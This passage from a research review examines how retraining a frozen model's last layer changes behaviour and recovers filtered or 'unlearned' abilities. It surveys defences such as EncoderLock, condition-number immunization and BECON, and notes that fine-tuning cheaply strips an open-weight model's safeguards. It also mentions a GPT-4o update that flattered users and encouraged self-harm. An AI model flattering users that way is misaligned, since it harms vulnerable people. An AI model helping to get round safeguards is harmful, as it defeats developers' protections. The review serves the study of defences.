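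Chen's group found that the base and chat versions differ most over about the first ten tokens of a response. The new matrix removed nearly all of that early difference but left some later in the response. This fits Sinii and colleagues' result with "To", as do individual answers. One problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new matrix, it correctly worked out the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. Another problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. With the new matrix, the model wrote a neat explanation but left out the "three times a week", so it answered 180 metres instead of 540.

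The correction also partly transfers between models. Chen and colleagues trained a version on Llama 2 7B that takes the model's highest token scores as input instead of its hidden state, so it could run on any model with the same vocabulary. Attaching it to the 13B model raised maths accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%. The correction had never been trained on the larger model's features, so the improvement must come mostly from getting that model to use abilities it already had.

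### HeadEdit

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, correct specific bad habits in models that have already had chat training. Their method doesn't use gradient training:

1. Collect prompts with one desirable and one undesirable response each, and run the frozen model over both.
2. Subtract the hidden states of the desirable response from those of the undesirable one, and find the few directions in which these differences vary most. Put those directions in a matrix V.
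3. When the model answers a new prompt, replace h with h − αVVᵀh at chosen positions. With α = 1 this removes the part of h that lies along those directions, and a larger α reverses it.

The next operation is multiplication by W, so the edit has the same effect as replacing the output matrix with W(I − αVVᵀ) at those positions. He's group tested it on whether models call an external tool only when they need one, whether they refuse only unsafe requests, and whether they keep to a correct fact when the user disputes it. Accuracy rose in all nine cases:

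| Model | Tool use | Refusals | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% → 66.1% | 60.6% → 71.6% | 37.8% → 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% → 54.9% | 65.7% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2% → 67.0% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 42.7% → 49.4% |

All three measures also improved on Qwen3-14B. Side effects on general ability, tested on Qwen3-4B with hard maths and science questions, were mostly small: four of six scores moved by no more than 1.1 points. The other two changes came from the edit for disputed facts, which lowered the maths score by 5.2 points and raised the science score by 3.8.

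Some of the gains are trade-offs. Before the edit, Qwen3-4B called a tool in 97.8% of cases where it didn't need one, compared with 52.9% afterward. But the published accuracies imply that the edit also cut the share of necessary calls the model made from 99.7% to about 81%. The balance is better overall, but worse for a user who cares mostly about missed calls.

He and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state just before the model began its answer, to predict whether a prompt needed a tool. Given a random prompt that needed a tool and a random prompt that didn't, the classifier ranked the first higher 93.9% of the time. The hidden state therefore contained the information, but the original output layer used it poorly, much as the original head did in the Waterbirds networks. For all three models, LoRA trained on the same pairs did worse than HeadEdit on tool use but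 better on disputed facts, so changing the inner layers still helps with some habits.

### Can a new head add knowledge or skill?

In principle, a new output matrix can store some facts. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive after a model's pretraining ends. The hidden state after "The chief executive of this company is" probably differs from the one for any other company, so the matrix could learn to give the new name a high score there. Because the hidden state has thousands of features, the matrix might memorise many such facts. But the frozen layers couldn't use the name in their calculations until the model had output it, and a question phrased differently might produce a hidden state for which the matrix doesn't give the name a high score.

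There seems to be no published measurement of how many new facts a language model can learn this way. The closest evidence concerns models whose inner layers were trained too. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), a study of where fine-tuning stores new facts, reports much the same pattern of results with the original output matrix as with the fine-tuned one. This suggests that full fine-tuning puts most of the new knowledge elsewhere, but it doesn't show what a head could learn if it were the only part allowed to change. (Bringing back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove is a different problem, because traces of it may survive in the features.)

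The training data may also partly explain why models in experiments like Chen's gained no new knowledge. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, trained models on instructions and responses with LoRA, which can change the features. LoRA still mainly changed how sentences begin, and using 52 or 326 times as much data did not significantly improve the results. Full fine-tuning changed the responses more, but often made them less accurate. If even LoRA learns mostly style from such data, a linear head trained to imitate chat responses is unlikely to learn much else.

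A new head can help with multi-step tasks by making the model write out intermediate steps, because each written step lets the frozen layers do more computation. The maths gains in Chen's and Sinii's experiments probably come largely from this. But the frozen layers still have to carry out each step, and neither experiment shows a model performing a kind of step that it couldn't perform before.

Wangni (2025), in *GPT Carry-On*, goes beyond a new head by training extra layers between a frozen model and its output matrix. The larger versions are small transformers, which can combine the final hidden states of different tokens and compute new features from them, whereas a linear head sees only the current position. The add-on can still be smaller than a linear head. Wangni describes one with 100 million weights, less than a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary output matrix. For the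 transformer versions, the paper reports only how quickly the training loss falls, which doesn't show whether the extra layers learned a new skill.

The maths results come from the smallest version, which has two linear layers and takes up less than 1 MB. It reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original. If there is nothing nonlinear in between, this is equivalent to a modest change to the output matrix. After training on 1,000 worked solutions, a 3-billion-weight Qwen chat model improved from 26% to 46% on school-level maths problems, and a 7-billion-weight one from 56% to 60%.

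The starting scores cast doubt on Wangni's claim that this helps a small model "to emerge reasoning capability". In Chen's tests, a Qwen chat model of the smaller size solved 72% of such problems. Wangni's prompt lacked the usual chat format and included a sample answer of 1000, which the paper acknowledges could mislead the model. The add-on may mostly have taught the model to cope with this prompt. Each score also comes from only 100 questions, so a gain of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

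### Recent large models

Nobody appears to have published a test of training only the output matrix of a recent large language model to change the text it generates. The largest model in Chen's experiments was Llama 2 13B, which dates from 2023. HeadEdit, which edits a few directions instead of training the matrix, has been tried on a newer model of about the same size. Ulanovski and colleagues, who studied classification, list both text generation and models with 70 billion or more weights as unexplored.

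The effect of scale on these results is hard to predict. A larger model probably has more unused abilities for a new head to bring out, and Llama 2 13B did recover a larger share of the maths gain than the 7B version. But Qwen 3B, the strongest base model that Chen's group tested, gained only 3.2 points, perhaps because it already answered most of the problems correctly. Four models are too few to separate these effects. The most useful missing experiment would be to train only the output matrix of a large, recent base model, fine-tune all of a second copy on the same data, and test both copies on facts and procedures that were absent from pretraining.

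## Can a developer stop a new last layer from recovering an unwanted ability?

A developer who wants to release a model without some ability can leave related material out of the training data or alter the weights after training. Either method can hinder someone who trains only a new last layer, at least in small tests and for a task the developer specified in advance, but neither has worked well against someone who retrains the whole model.

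### Leaving material out of the training data

*Data filtering* removes material on a subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. It appeals to developers who release weights because other safeguards are easy to undo. A model trained to refuse certain requests still has the ability to fulfill them, but a model that never saw the material may never develop that ability.

But a new head can work on a subject that the frozen layers never encountered. It only needs features that separate the new classes, and the frozen layers may have learned such features from other material. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, in effect tested this on harmless photographs. They trained image classifiers without some of the classes, froze the layers below the head and fitted new linear heads to the full set of classes. For comparison, they did the same with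 classifiers that had seen every class. The table gives the heads' accuracy on only the classes left out of the first group's training.

| Data set | Classes left out | Head on unfiltered model | Head on filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
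| Tiny ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% |

The filtered models' original heads scored 0% on these classes, so anyone who tested only the models' own answers would have concluded that the filtering worked perfectly. A new head recovered most of the accuracy in every row except the last. It did worse when more classes were missing, perhaps because it had to distinguish the missing classes from each other as well as from the familiar ones.

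Accuracy on one class can mislead, because a head that predicts that class too often will score higher on it. On CIFAR-10, the new head for the model with one missing class scored 90.5% on the other nine, compared with 94.7% for the original head. Overpredicting the missing class may also partly explain why the filtered model unexpectedly did better than the unfiltered one on CIFAR-100, as may the small test set, which has only 100 images per class.

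How much of an ability survives filtering seems to depend on details of the set-up. In a similar experiment in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026), a new head reached only 45.1% on a class the model had never seen.

### A genome model that never saw certain viruses

Filtering training data has been the main safeguard for open-weight models of DNA and proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 7-billion-weight version could still predict how mutations affect proteins from such viruses. They scored its predictions by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, which is 1 when the predicted and measured orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

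Without new training, Evo 2's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.034 with the laboratory measurements. A linear head on its frozen features, fitted to some of the measurements and scored on the rest, reached 0.159. That is about the same as for the direct predictions of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses. Fine-tuning all of Evo 2 raised the correlation of its direct predictions to 0.164, only slightly above the linear head's.

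The new last layer was trained on measurements of the property it had to predict, whereas the direct predictions were made without them. Anyone with the same measurements could have achieved some of its accuracy using any reasonable way of turning sequences into numbers. The rise from 0.034 to 0.159 may therefore partly reflect this training, rather than an ability that filtering hid but did not remove.

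Wei's group ran a control that helps separate the two. They fitted the same kind of head to features from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained to model genomes. The best head on Evo 2's features scored 52.8% higher than the control, which puts the control at about 0.10. So roughly two thirds of the 0.159 could be reached without a genome model, and Evo 2's features added only about 0.055. The control is a much fairer baseline than Evo 2's direct predictions.

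Matching ESM-2 is also a modest result, because ESM-2 had no labels for this comparison and is relatively poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. ESM-2 is also a different kind of model, so the comparison can't show how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering.

The correlation of 0.159 is also low. Its square is 0.025, so the predicted ranking accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the measured one. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and write that the model's abilities are still limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". They conclude that developers should not rely on filtering alone.

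### Filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model

Measuring what a model loses from filtering requires a matching model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained every version for the same number of steps, and varied whether the data included viral proteins.

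One test fitted a logistic regression to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Its inputs were a frozen model's attention weights, which record how strongly each position in the sequence draws on each other position. The regression is therefore a linear head on frozen internals, though not strictly a new last layer. Another test scored the model's direct predictions of mutation effects, again by rank correlation. The table shows how much filtering lowered each score on viral proteins.

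| Model size | Linear head on frozen model, contacts | Direct prediction, mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 1.6 points | no significant change |
| 650 million weights | 1.7 points | 0.068 |
| 3 billion weights | 2.8 points | 0.124 |

The two columns use different units, so they can't be compared directly, but a loss of 0.124 is large for this task. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by only 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of scale on the viral task and almost none of it for other proteins.

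Removing the data gave much less protection on the frozen-model task, where performance fell by under 3 percentage points. One likely reason is that viral and other proteins fold by largely the same rules, so a model can learn what this task needs from the remaining data. In terms of task diversity theory, those data would already cover the features that the target task needs. Predicting mutation effects probably depends more on patterns specific to the missing proteins.

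The most informative experiment would train a new last layer, or head, to predict mutation effects on both a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. Neither study did this. Wei's group fitted a head for mutation effects but had no unfiltered twin to compare with, and Maiwald's group had the twins but used the linear head for a different task. It is still unclear how much of the loss in the right-hand column a new head could recover.

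Full fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had left out, until their average scores matched those of the corresponding unfiltered models. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or just under 80 dollars of rented computing. Pretraining that model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, estimated at 6 per weight per token, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent as much computation. Larger models needed more computation, and the estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, which is easy for proteins because most of the data are public.

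All of these scores are proxies. Maiwald's group stress that they measured only ability on viral proteins, and that there is no accepted way to convert this into a measure of the ability to cause harm. They also trained only one copy of each model and used only one architecture.

For language models, the evidence on filtering is somewhat better. Maiwald and colleagues describe work by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dual-use material out of the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Restoring the lost performance took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, orders of magnitude more than it takes to undo safeguards added after pretraining. But Maiwald's group estimates that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

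### Forgetting that affects only the answers

A developer who has already trained a model on the unwanted material can try to remove that material's influence, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. Most tests of unlearning check the model's answers. Gao's group also checked the features, and for many methods the two checks gave opposite results.

They applied six unlearning methods to one class of CIFAR-10. Every method reduced the model's accuracy on that class to below 1%, but new linear heads trained on the same frozen networks scored between 62% and 93%. For the two methods at the top of that range, the new head came within 2 points of the 94% it reached on the original network. For three of the six methods, though, it scored below the 77% it reached on a network that had never seen the class. Yong and colleagues got a less favourable result for a developer, with new heads scoring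 about 70% to 83% after several methods, against 45.1% on a model that had never seen the class.

Neural collapse helps explain why unlearning can change a model's answers but leave its features largely intact. In a collapsed network, the head's row for each class points towards that class's cluster of features. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning often turns the forgotten class's row away from its cluster but leaves the cluster largely intact. They also proved that, if the original network has collapsed, changing only the head can reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero and keep full accuracy on the others, which is enough to pass the usual tests. They got similar results in experiments that applied existing unlearning methods to the head alone.

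Unlearning that changes only the last layer offers no protection against last-layer retraining, because the user replaces that layer. Gao's group propose tying each row of the last layer's weights to the average features of its class, so that the network can't forget a class without changing its features. New last layers then recovered much less of the unwanted ability.

### EncoderLock

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Probe-Me-Not*, designed a defence specifically against new heads. Their method, EncoderLock, changes a small number of weights in the frozen part of an image network (the encoder) so that its features become useless for a prohibited task but stay good for a permitted one. It works in rounds:

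1. Run examples of both tasks through the network and measure how strongly each weight affects the loss on each task.
2. Select the weights with the highest ratio of influence on the prohibited task to influence on the permitted one.
3. Train only the weights selected so far, to make the permitted task's loss L_P small and the prohibited task's loss L_X large.
4. Train a fresh head on the prohibited task from scratch. If it still does well, start another round.

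The quantity that the training minimises in step 3 is

L_P + log(1 + α L_P / L_X)

where α sets the strength of the lock. The second term shrinks as L_X grows, and the logarithm keeps it from overwhelming the first. Step 4 matters because a lock tuned against one fixed head might fail against another. Ding's group tested two earlier methods that lacked this step. The prohibited classes still formed clusters in the features, so a new head could often classify them.

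The main test of EncoderLock used five collections of digit images, such as handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. It permitted one collection at a time and prohibited the others. Across two network designs, accuracy on the prohibited collections fell by an average of 64% to 86% of its original value, depending on the network and the permitted collection. Accuracy on the permitted collection never fell by more than 3.8% of its original value. Random guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so the largest drops are close to a complete block. EncoderLock changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

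The protection worked less well when the permitted and prohibited tasks were similar. When Ding and colleagues permitted reading computer-generated digits and prohibited reading house numbers, one of the networks with a new last layer still read 41% of the house numbers correctly, down from 90%.

A second test was closer to a real misuse. The permitted task was to recognise ten kinds of everyday object, and the prohibited one was to classify military vehicles. The researchers varied how much the developer knew about the prohibited task:

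| What the developer had | Permitted task | Prohibited task |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 96.6% | 60.6% |
| Labelled pictures of military vehicles | 94.2% | 11.5% |
| The same pictures without labels | 93.4% | 18.3% |
| Only a description of the subject | 92.9% | 23.7% |

For the last row, a language model wrote prompts for an image generator, and the developer built the lock from the synthetic pictures. The lock's effectiveness depended heavily on the quality of the prompts. Handwritten prompts left accuracy on the prohibited task at 41.8%, and the language model's first attempt left it at 38.6%. The lock also damaged recognition of a related subject, firearms, more than that of ordinary vehicles or animals, apparently because the altered network focused less on gun barrels.

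Ding's group also tested whether a larger head could get around the lock. They tried 16 head designs with one to four layers, the largest with 136 million weights, on one pair of digit collections. All scored above 99% on the permitted collection, but none scored above 17.9% on the prohibited one. According to the group, the lock also held when the user had the entire prohibited data set instead of a tenth of it.

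These results are strong, but Ding and colleagues assume that the user can obtain features from the encoder without being able to see or change its weights. This assumption fits a company that sells features through an online service. The experiments don't cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and can fine-tune the encoder. The developer also has to specify the prohibited task in advance, and all the tests involved image classification.

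### Making the head slow to train

*Immunization* means altering a model's weights before release so that they are hard to adapt to chosen tasks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely for a user who fits a linear head by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the head's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

With squared error, the loss is a bowl. The bowl may be round, or it may be a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. In a valley, a step small enough to be safe on the steep sides makes very little progress along the floor. The *condition number* κ measures this. It is the bowl's greatest curvature divided by its smallest, and both depend only on the features and not on the labels. A round bowl has κ = 1. If w₀ is the starting head, w* the best one and w_t the head after t steps of a suitable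 fixed size, then

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

The right-hand side falls to 1% of its starting value after ln(100) / −ln(1 − 1/κ) steps, or about 4.6κ when κ is large. This drop takes 44 steps at κ = 10 and about 46,000 at κ = 10,000.

Zheng's group therefore train the frozen layers to raise κ for the unwanted task, while lowering it for the permitted task and keeping the model accurate on that task. Whether this is possible depends on the data. If the inputs for both tasks vary most and least in exactly the same directions, no linear feature extractor can raise κ for one task and lower it for the other. EncoderLock had a similar difficulty when the two tasks were alike.

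Zheng and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for the unwanted task. In a linear model of house data, the permitted task was to predict lot size and the unwanted one was to predict sale price. Immunization multiplied κ by 19 for sale price and divided it by 19 for lot size. They combine the two factors into a single score, 356 in this case, but only the increase for sale price slows down the unwanted task, while the decrease for lot size makes the permitted task easier.

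They then immunized two image networks that others had trained on ImageNet. The unwanted tasks were recognising car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken.

| Network | Unwanted task | κ, unwanted task | κ, ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
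| ViT | Car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT | Countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The theory covers only linear feature extractors, so it is encouraging that κ moved in the intended directions in all four cases. New heads for car models also learned more slowly on the immunized networks than on networks treated with rival methods. (Memory limits forced the group to estimate κ from random samples of 100 images, so the exact factors are uncertain.)

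For large κ, the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, so the factors in the third column suggest that fitting would take 2.4 to 21 times as many steps. This is a small obstacle for someone who has stored the features. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts, even 46,000 steps would take only about a thousandth of the computation needed to extract the features.

### Slow to learn and impossible to learn

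A high condition number can make a head slow to train without removing anything the head could use. In the toy model, with independent inputs of variance one, a developer who wants to block x₂ could release the features x₁ and x₂/100 instead of leaving x₂ out. The curvature in the second direction is then 1/10,000 of the curvature in the first, so the condition number κ is 10,000.

A user who wants x₂ needs a weight of 100 on the second feature. Gradient descent from zero, with the step size that the bound assumes, reaches a weight of only 9.5 after 1,000 steps, which gives an R² of 0.18. R² reaches 0.99 after about 23,000 steps, and the least-squares formula gives the weight of 100 directly, so someone who stopped at 1,000 steps might wrongly conclude that the features contain little information about x₂. If the developer had released only x₁, R² would be zero by any method.

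The same holds in general for the linear models in Zheng and colleagues' theory. They note that if the feature extractor is invertible, meaning that its inputs can be worked out from its outputs, immunization does not harm the permitted task, because a suitable head can undo the change exactly. This argument also applies to the unwanted task, so the best head for that task is as accurate as before but takes longer to reach by training. In practice, rounding errors or a penalty on large weights could still keep a user from reaching it.

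A defence that removes information has to leave features on which no linear head can predict the concept with a lower loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss. *LEACE* (2023) calls this *linear guardedness*. One way to achieve it is to give every class the same average features, so that any linear head's average score is also the same for every class. With a convex loss, replacing each example's score with its class average can't increase the average loss. Since the class averages are all the same, this replacement gives a constant answer, which is therefore at least as good as the head. This holds however the user trains the head, and for however many steps.

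*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only linear heads. A nonlinear head may still recover the concept, just as a nonlinear head could recover the product x₁x₂ in the toy model when no linear head could. The guarantee also covers only the features the developer erased the concept from, and anyone who downloads the model gets the layers before those features too.

It is hard to tell from the published results which kind of protection EncoderLock gives. Of the 16 heads that Ding's group tried, 12 had exactly the same accuracy on the prohibited digits, 17.89%, most likely because they gave every image the same answer. That would happen if the features no longer distinguished the digits, but it could also happen if the differences had become so small that training stopped before the heads had learned anything. Ding's group trained all 16 heads step by step with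 a rule for stopping early, so the results fit either explanation.

### Flat regions

Training can be fast even when the condition number κ is high. With the features x₁ and x₂/100, κ is 10,000 whatever the target is, but training learns the target x₁ in a single step. For the target 2x₁ − x₂, the first step raises R² to 0.8, and only the remaining 0.2 is slow to learn. The convergence bound is an upper limit on the remaining error, so training can be much faster than the bound implies.

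Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and also derive a lower limit, which depends on both κ and how steep the loss is along the training path. To keep recovery of an unwanted task slow, a developer therefore needs both a high condition number and a *plateau*, a region around the released weights where the task's loss is nearly flat. Their method, BECON, penalizes any large drop in that loss after one small step in the steepest direction. It also replaces the full calculation of κ, which is impractical for a large language model, with an estimate that takes little compute.

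In their tests, adding the plateau reduced harmful responses more than raising the condition number did. They simulated a company that fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on customers' data, a fifth of it harmful, and then measured the share of malicious prompts that got a harmful response. The share was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with a higher condition number alone, 10.4% with the plateau alone, and 3.7% with both.

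The protection was weaker when the simulated user had the weights and trained only on harmful examples. The share of harmful responses rose from 1% after 5 passes over the data to 52.5% after 100, close to the 55% to 56% for two older defences. Nguyen's group conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also lowered some general abilities. For example, the score on a set of school science questions fell from 76.3% to 71.7%.

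All of these attacks changed the model's inner layers. For a new linear head on frozen features, flatness is less of a separate requirement, because with squared error the loss can be nearly flat far from its minimum only if the curvature is very low in some direction that the task needs. With the feature x₂/100, for example, the loss has almost no slope where a head for x₂ starts from zero. A plateau around the released head may not help the developer, since the user discards that head and can start the new one anywhere.

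Two other results cast doubt on immunization more broadly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, prove a fundamental limit on a wide class of defences that work by slowing training, including one of their own, when the user knows enough about the defence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods, not including EncoderLock, and found none reliable.

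## Which capabilities spread this way when weights are released?

The ability to recognise, classify or score things should spread most easily, because a user can add it to a released model by training a new last layer on labelled examples. The abilities to write text or code and to carry out long tasks also spread, but mostly because the released model already has them, and a new last layer contributes little.

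### What the user still has to pay for

Leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the features its developer paid to train, usually for free. To retrain the last layer, they then need to pay only for labelled examples and a little computing.

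The labels usually cost the most. At one minute per text, labeling the 10,000 texts in the earlier cost example would take about 167 hours. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid their annotators 25 dollars an hour for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of model downloads. At that rate, the labels would cost about 4,200 dollars, while renting a chip for the few minutes needed to compute the features should cost less than a dollar.

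An ability should spread faster where labels are public or easy to make, as with the topics of news articles, than where each label takes a laboratory measurement or a specialist's time. Chan and colleagues thought it plausible that synthetic data would greatly reduce the cost of specialised training sets, although researchers disagreed in 2023 about how well such data worked.

Only one person has to pay for the labels, though. Whoever fits a new head can publish it, and anyone with the same weights can use it immediately. A ten-class head for Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 160 kilobytes. Fitting one takes little expertise because standard statistics software can do it. Its purpose depends only on the new labels, so the features that help a website flag abusive posts could also help a government flag posts that criticise it.

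### Generation and long tasks

A head that scores text can improve generation indirectly, by choosing among several attempts. Suppose a model writes a usable answer 5% of the time, and a head accepts 90% of the usable answers and 10% of the others. Then 32% of the accepted answers are usable. The model has to make about seven attempts for each accepted answer, which is practical for short texts. But this method doesn't help if the model never writes a usable answer.

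Long tasks are harder to improve this way because errors compound. HeadEdit improved Qwen3-4B's decisions about tools overall, but cut the share of necessary calls the model made from 99.7% to about 81%. If misses are independent and the model gets no second chance, its chance of making every call in a task that needs ten would fall from 97% to 12%. An edit that improves the average decision could therefore make a model worse at long tasks. Experiments with new heads seem to have measured only short answers and single decisions so far, so there is no direct evidence that a new head makes a model better at carrying out tasks over many steps.

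Agents spread anyway, because developers release models that can already do the work. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, beat every rival with it on a leaderboard for web-interface coding, and published the full weights eleven days later. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the same model with its original head.

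The same holds for more dangerous skills. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete software exploits on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which its American developer had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committee adds that a user can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

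Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, put more weight on the obstacles. They expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing and expertise. Several of them work for Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, so they have an interest in the question. Both accounts can be right, because one person can remove the safeguards once for everybody, as Tse's group acknowledge, but every user has to pay to run the model.

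That running cost varies widely with the model's size. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, they fill two terabytes, or the memory of 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had 406 million weights. Those take up less than a gigabyte, which an ordinary laptop can handle. A person with little money can therefore fit heads to small models at home, but has to rent access to the largest ones from someone with the hardware.

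### Fine-tuning is cheap too

Heads are less of a special concern than their low cost suggests, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning are also cheap. Undoing the filter on the largest protein model with full fine-tuning, for example, cost less than 80 dollars. These costs are also falling. Chan and colleagues describe how LoRA cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of about 10,000. Combining LoRA with lower numerical precision then cut the memory needed for fine-tuning to about a fifteenth. They also discuss ways for many people to share the work, such as training one component for a language and another for a task, then combining them.

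A release lets users reach the best result of any method they have the resources to run, so a new head's score is a lower bound on what the release enables. A head that performs an unwanted task well shows that the release enables that task, but fine-tuning may still succeed where a head fails, as it did on the speckled CIFAR-10 images. A developer who tests a model only with linear heads can find a danger but can't rule one out, so these tests will seldom settle whether a release is safe.

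A few situations remain in which the head matters by itself. Some users can run a model but lack the extra memory to train it. Others have so few labels that full fine-tuning becomes unstable. And heads are unusually economical for anyone who wants to sort the same large archive in many ways. With a hundred heads, the user runs the frozen layers over the archive once and applies every head to the stored features. A hundred separately trained LoRAs would each produce different features, so the user would have to run the model over the archive a hundred times. (A single LoRA trained on all hundred tasks would avoid this, and a chat model can do some of the sorting from written instructions with no training at all.)

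### Features without the weights

A company can also sell features without releasing the model's weights. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes services that return features from open release and from services that fine-tune a closed model for a customer. A customer who buys features sends in texts, stores the numbers that come back, and fits a head to them. Someone who computed the same features from downloaded weights would get the same head.

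Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't by itself stop anyone from adapting a model in this way. The company can refuse a customer or cut one off, but it can't easily tell what the customer is doing, because it sees only the texts and not the labels or the head. A batch of social-media posts looks the same whether the customer wants to find spam or political opponents.

Developers can also release some of a model's layers and hide the rest. Huang's group compared two versions of Llama 2 70B, one with its first two layers hidden and one with its last two hidden. Customers could adapt both about equally well by training the public layers, but hiding the first two protected the model much better against attempts to reconstruct them.

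| What a user wants to do | With a feature service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a head to the final features | Yes | Yes |
| Attach a head to an earlier layer | Only if the service returns those features | Yes |
| Change the features by fine-tuning | Only if the service offers it | Yes |
| Keep the data away from the developer | No | Yes |
| Continue after the developer withdraws the model | No | Yes |

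Privacy may be the deciding factor for a hospital or law firm that can't send its records to another company, but it also prevents the developer from seeing harmful uses. Permanence helps in practice because a head works only with the features it was fitted to. When a service replaces its model with a newer one, all its customers' old heads become useless, whereas a downloaded copy provides the same features for as long as the user keeps the file.

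Because releasing weights is permanent, a developer also can't undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Sites that host weights can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users but not for someone determined to find a copy.

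### What Hugging Face records can show

Two studies examine how people reuse models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, August 2025) traces the family relations among 1.86 million models. In December 2025, Longpre's group published a study of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, and had people label 2,875 of the most popular ones in detail.

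Some of Laufer and colleagues' findings are what one would expect if classification spreads easily. Across the labelled models, 33% of downloads were of models that turn text into features and 18% were of models that turn images into features. The most downloaded model in their data was a classifier that detects sexually explicit images. They also found that 23% of adapted models have a different listed task from the model they came from. About 95% of these changes follow one general order, from feature extraction through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning.

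But none of this shows how many people retrain only the last layer. Laufer's group sorted links between models into four kinds: fine-tuning, adapters such as LoRA, merging, and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Longpre's annotators could choose among about twenty training methods, including supervised fine-tuning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but had no option for a new head on frozen layers. They could have put such a model under either of those two or under "Other". The 21% of downloads that Longpre and colleagues attribute to supervised fine-tuning may therefore include an unknown number of retrained heads.

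A change in a model's listed task doesn't reliably show that only the last layer was retrained. Turning a text generator into a classifier normally requires a new head, but the developer may have trained all the other layers too. And replacing an object classifier's head so that it recognises flowers doesn't change the listed task, because both models are image classifiers. The documentation often doesn't settle such cases. Laufer and colleagues found that descriptions of adapted models are on average about half as long as those of their parent models, and that about 30% contain wording typical of automatic generation.

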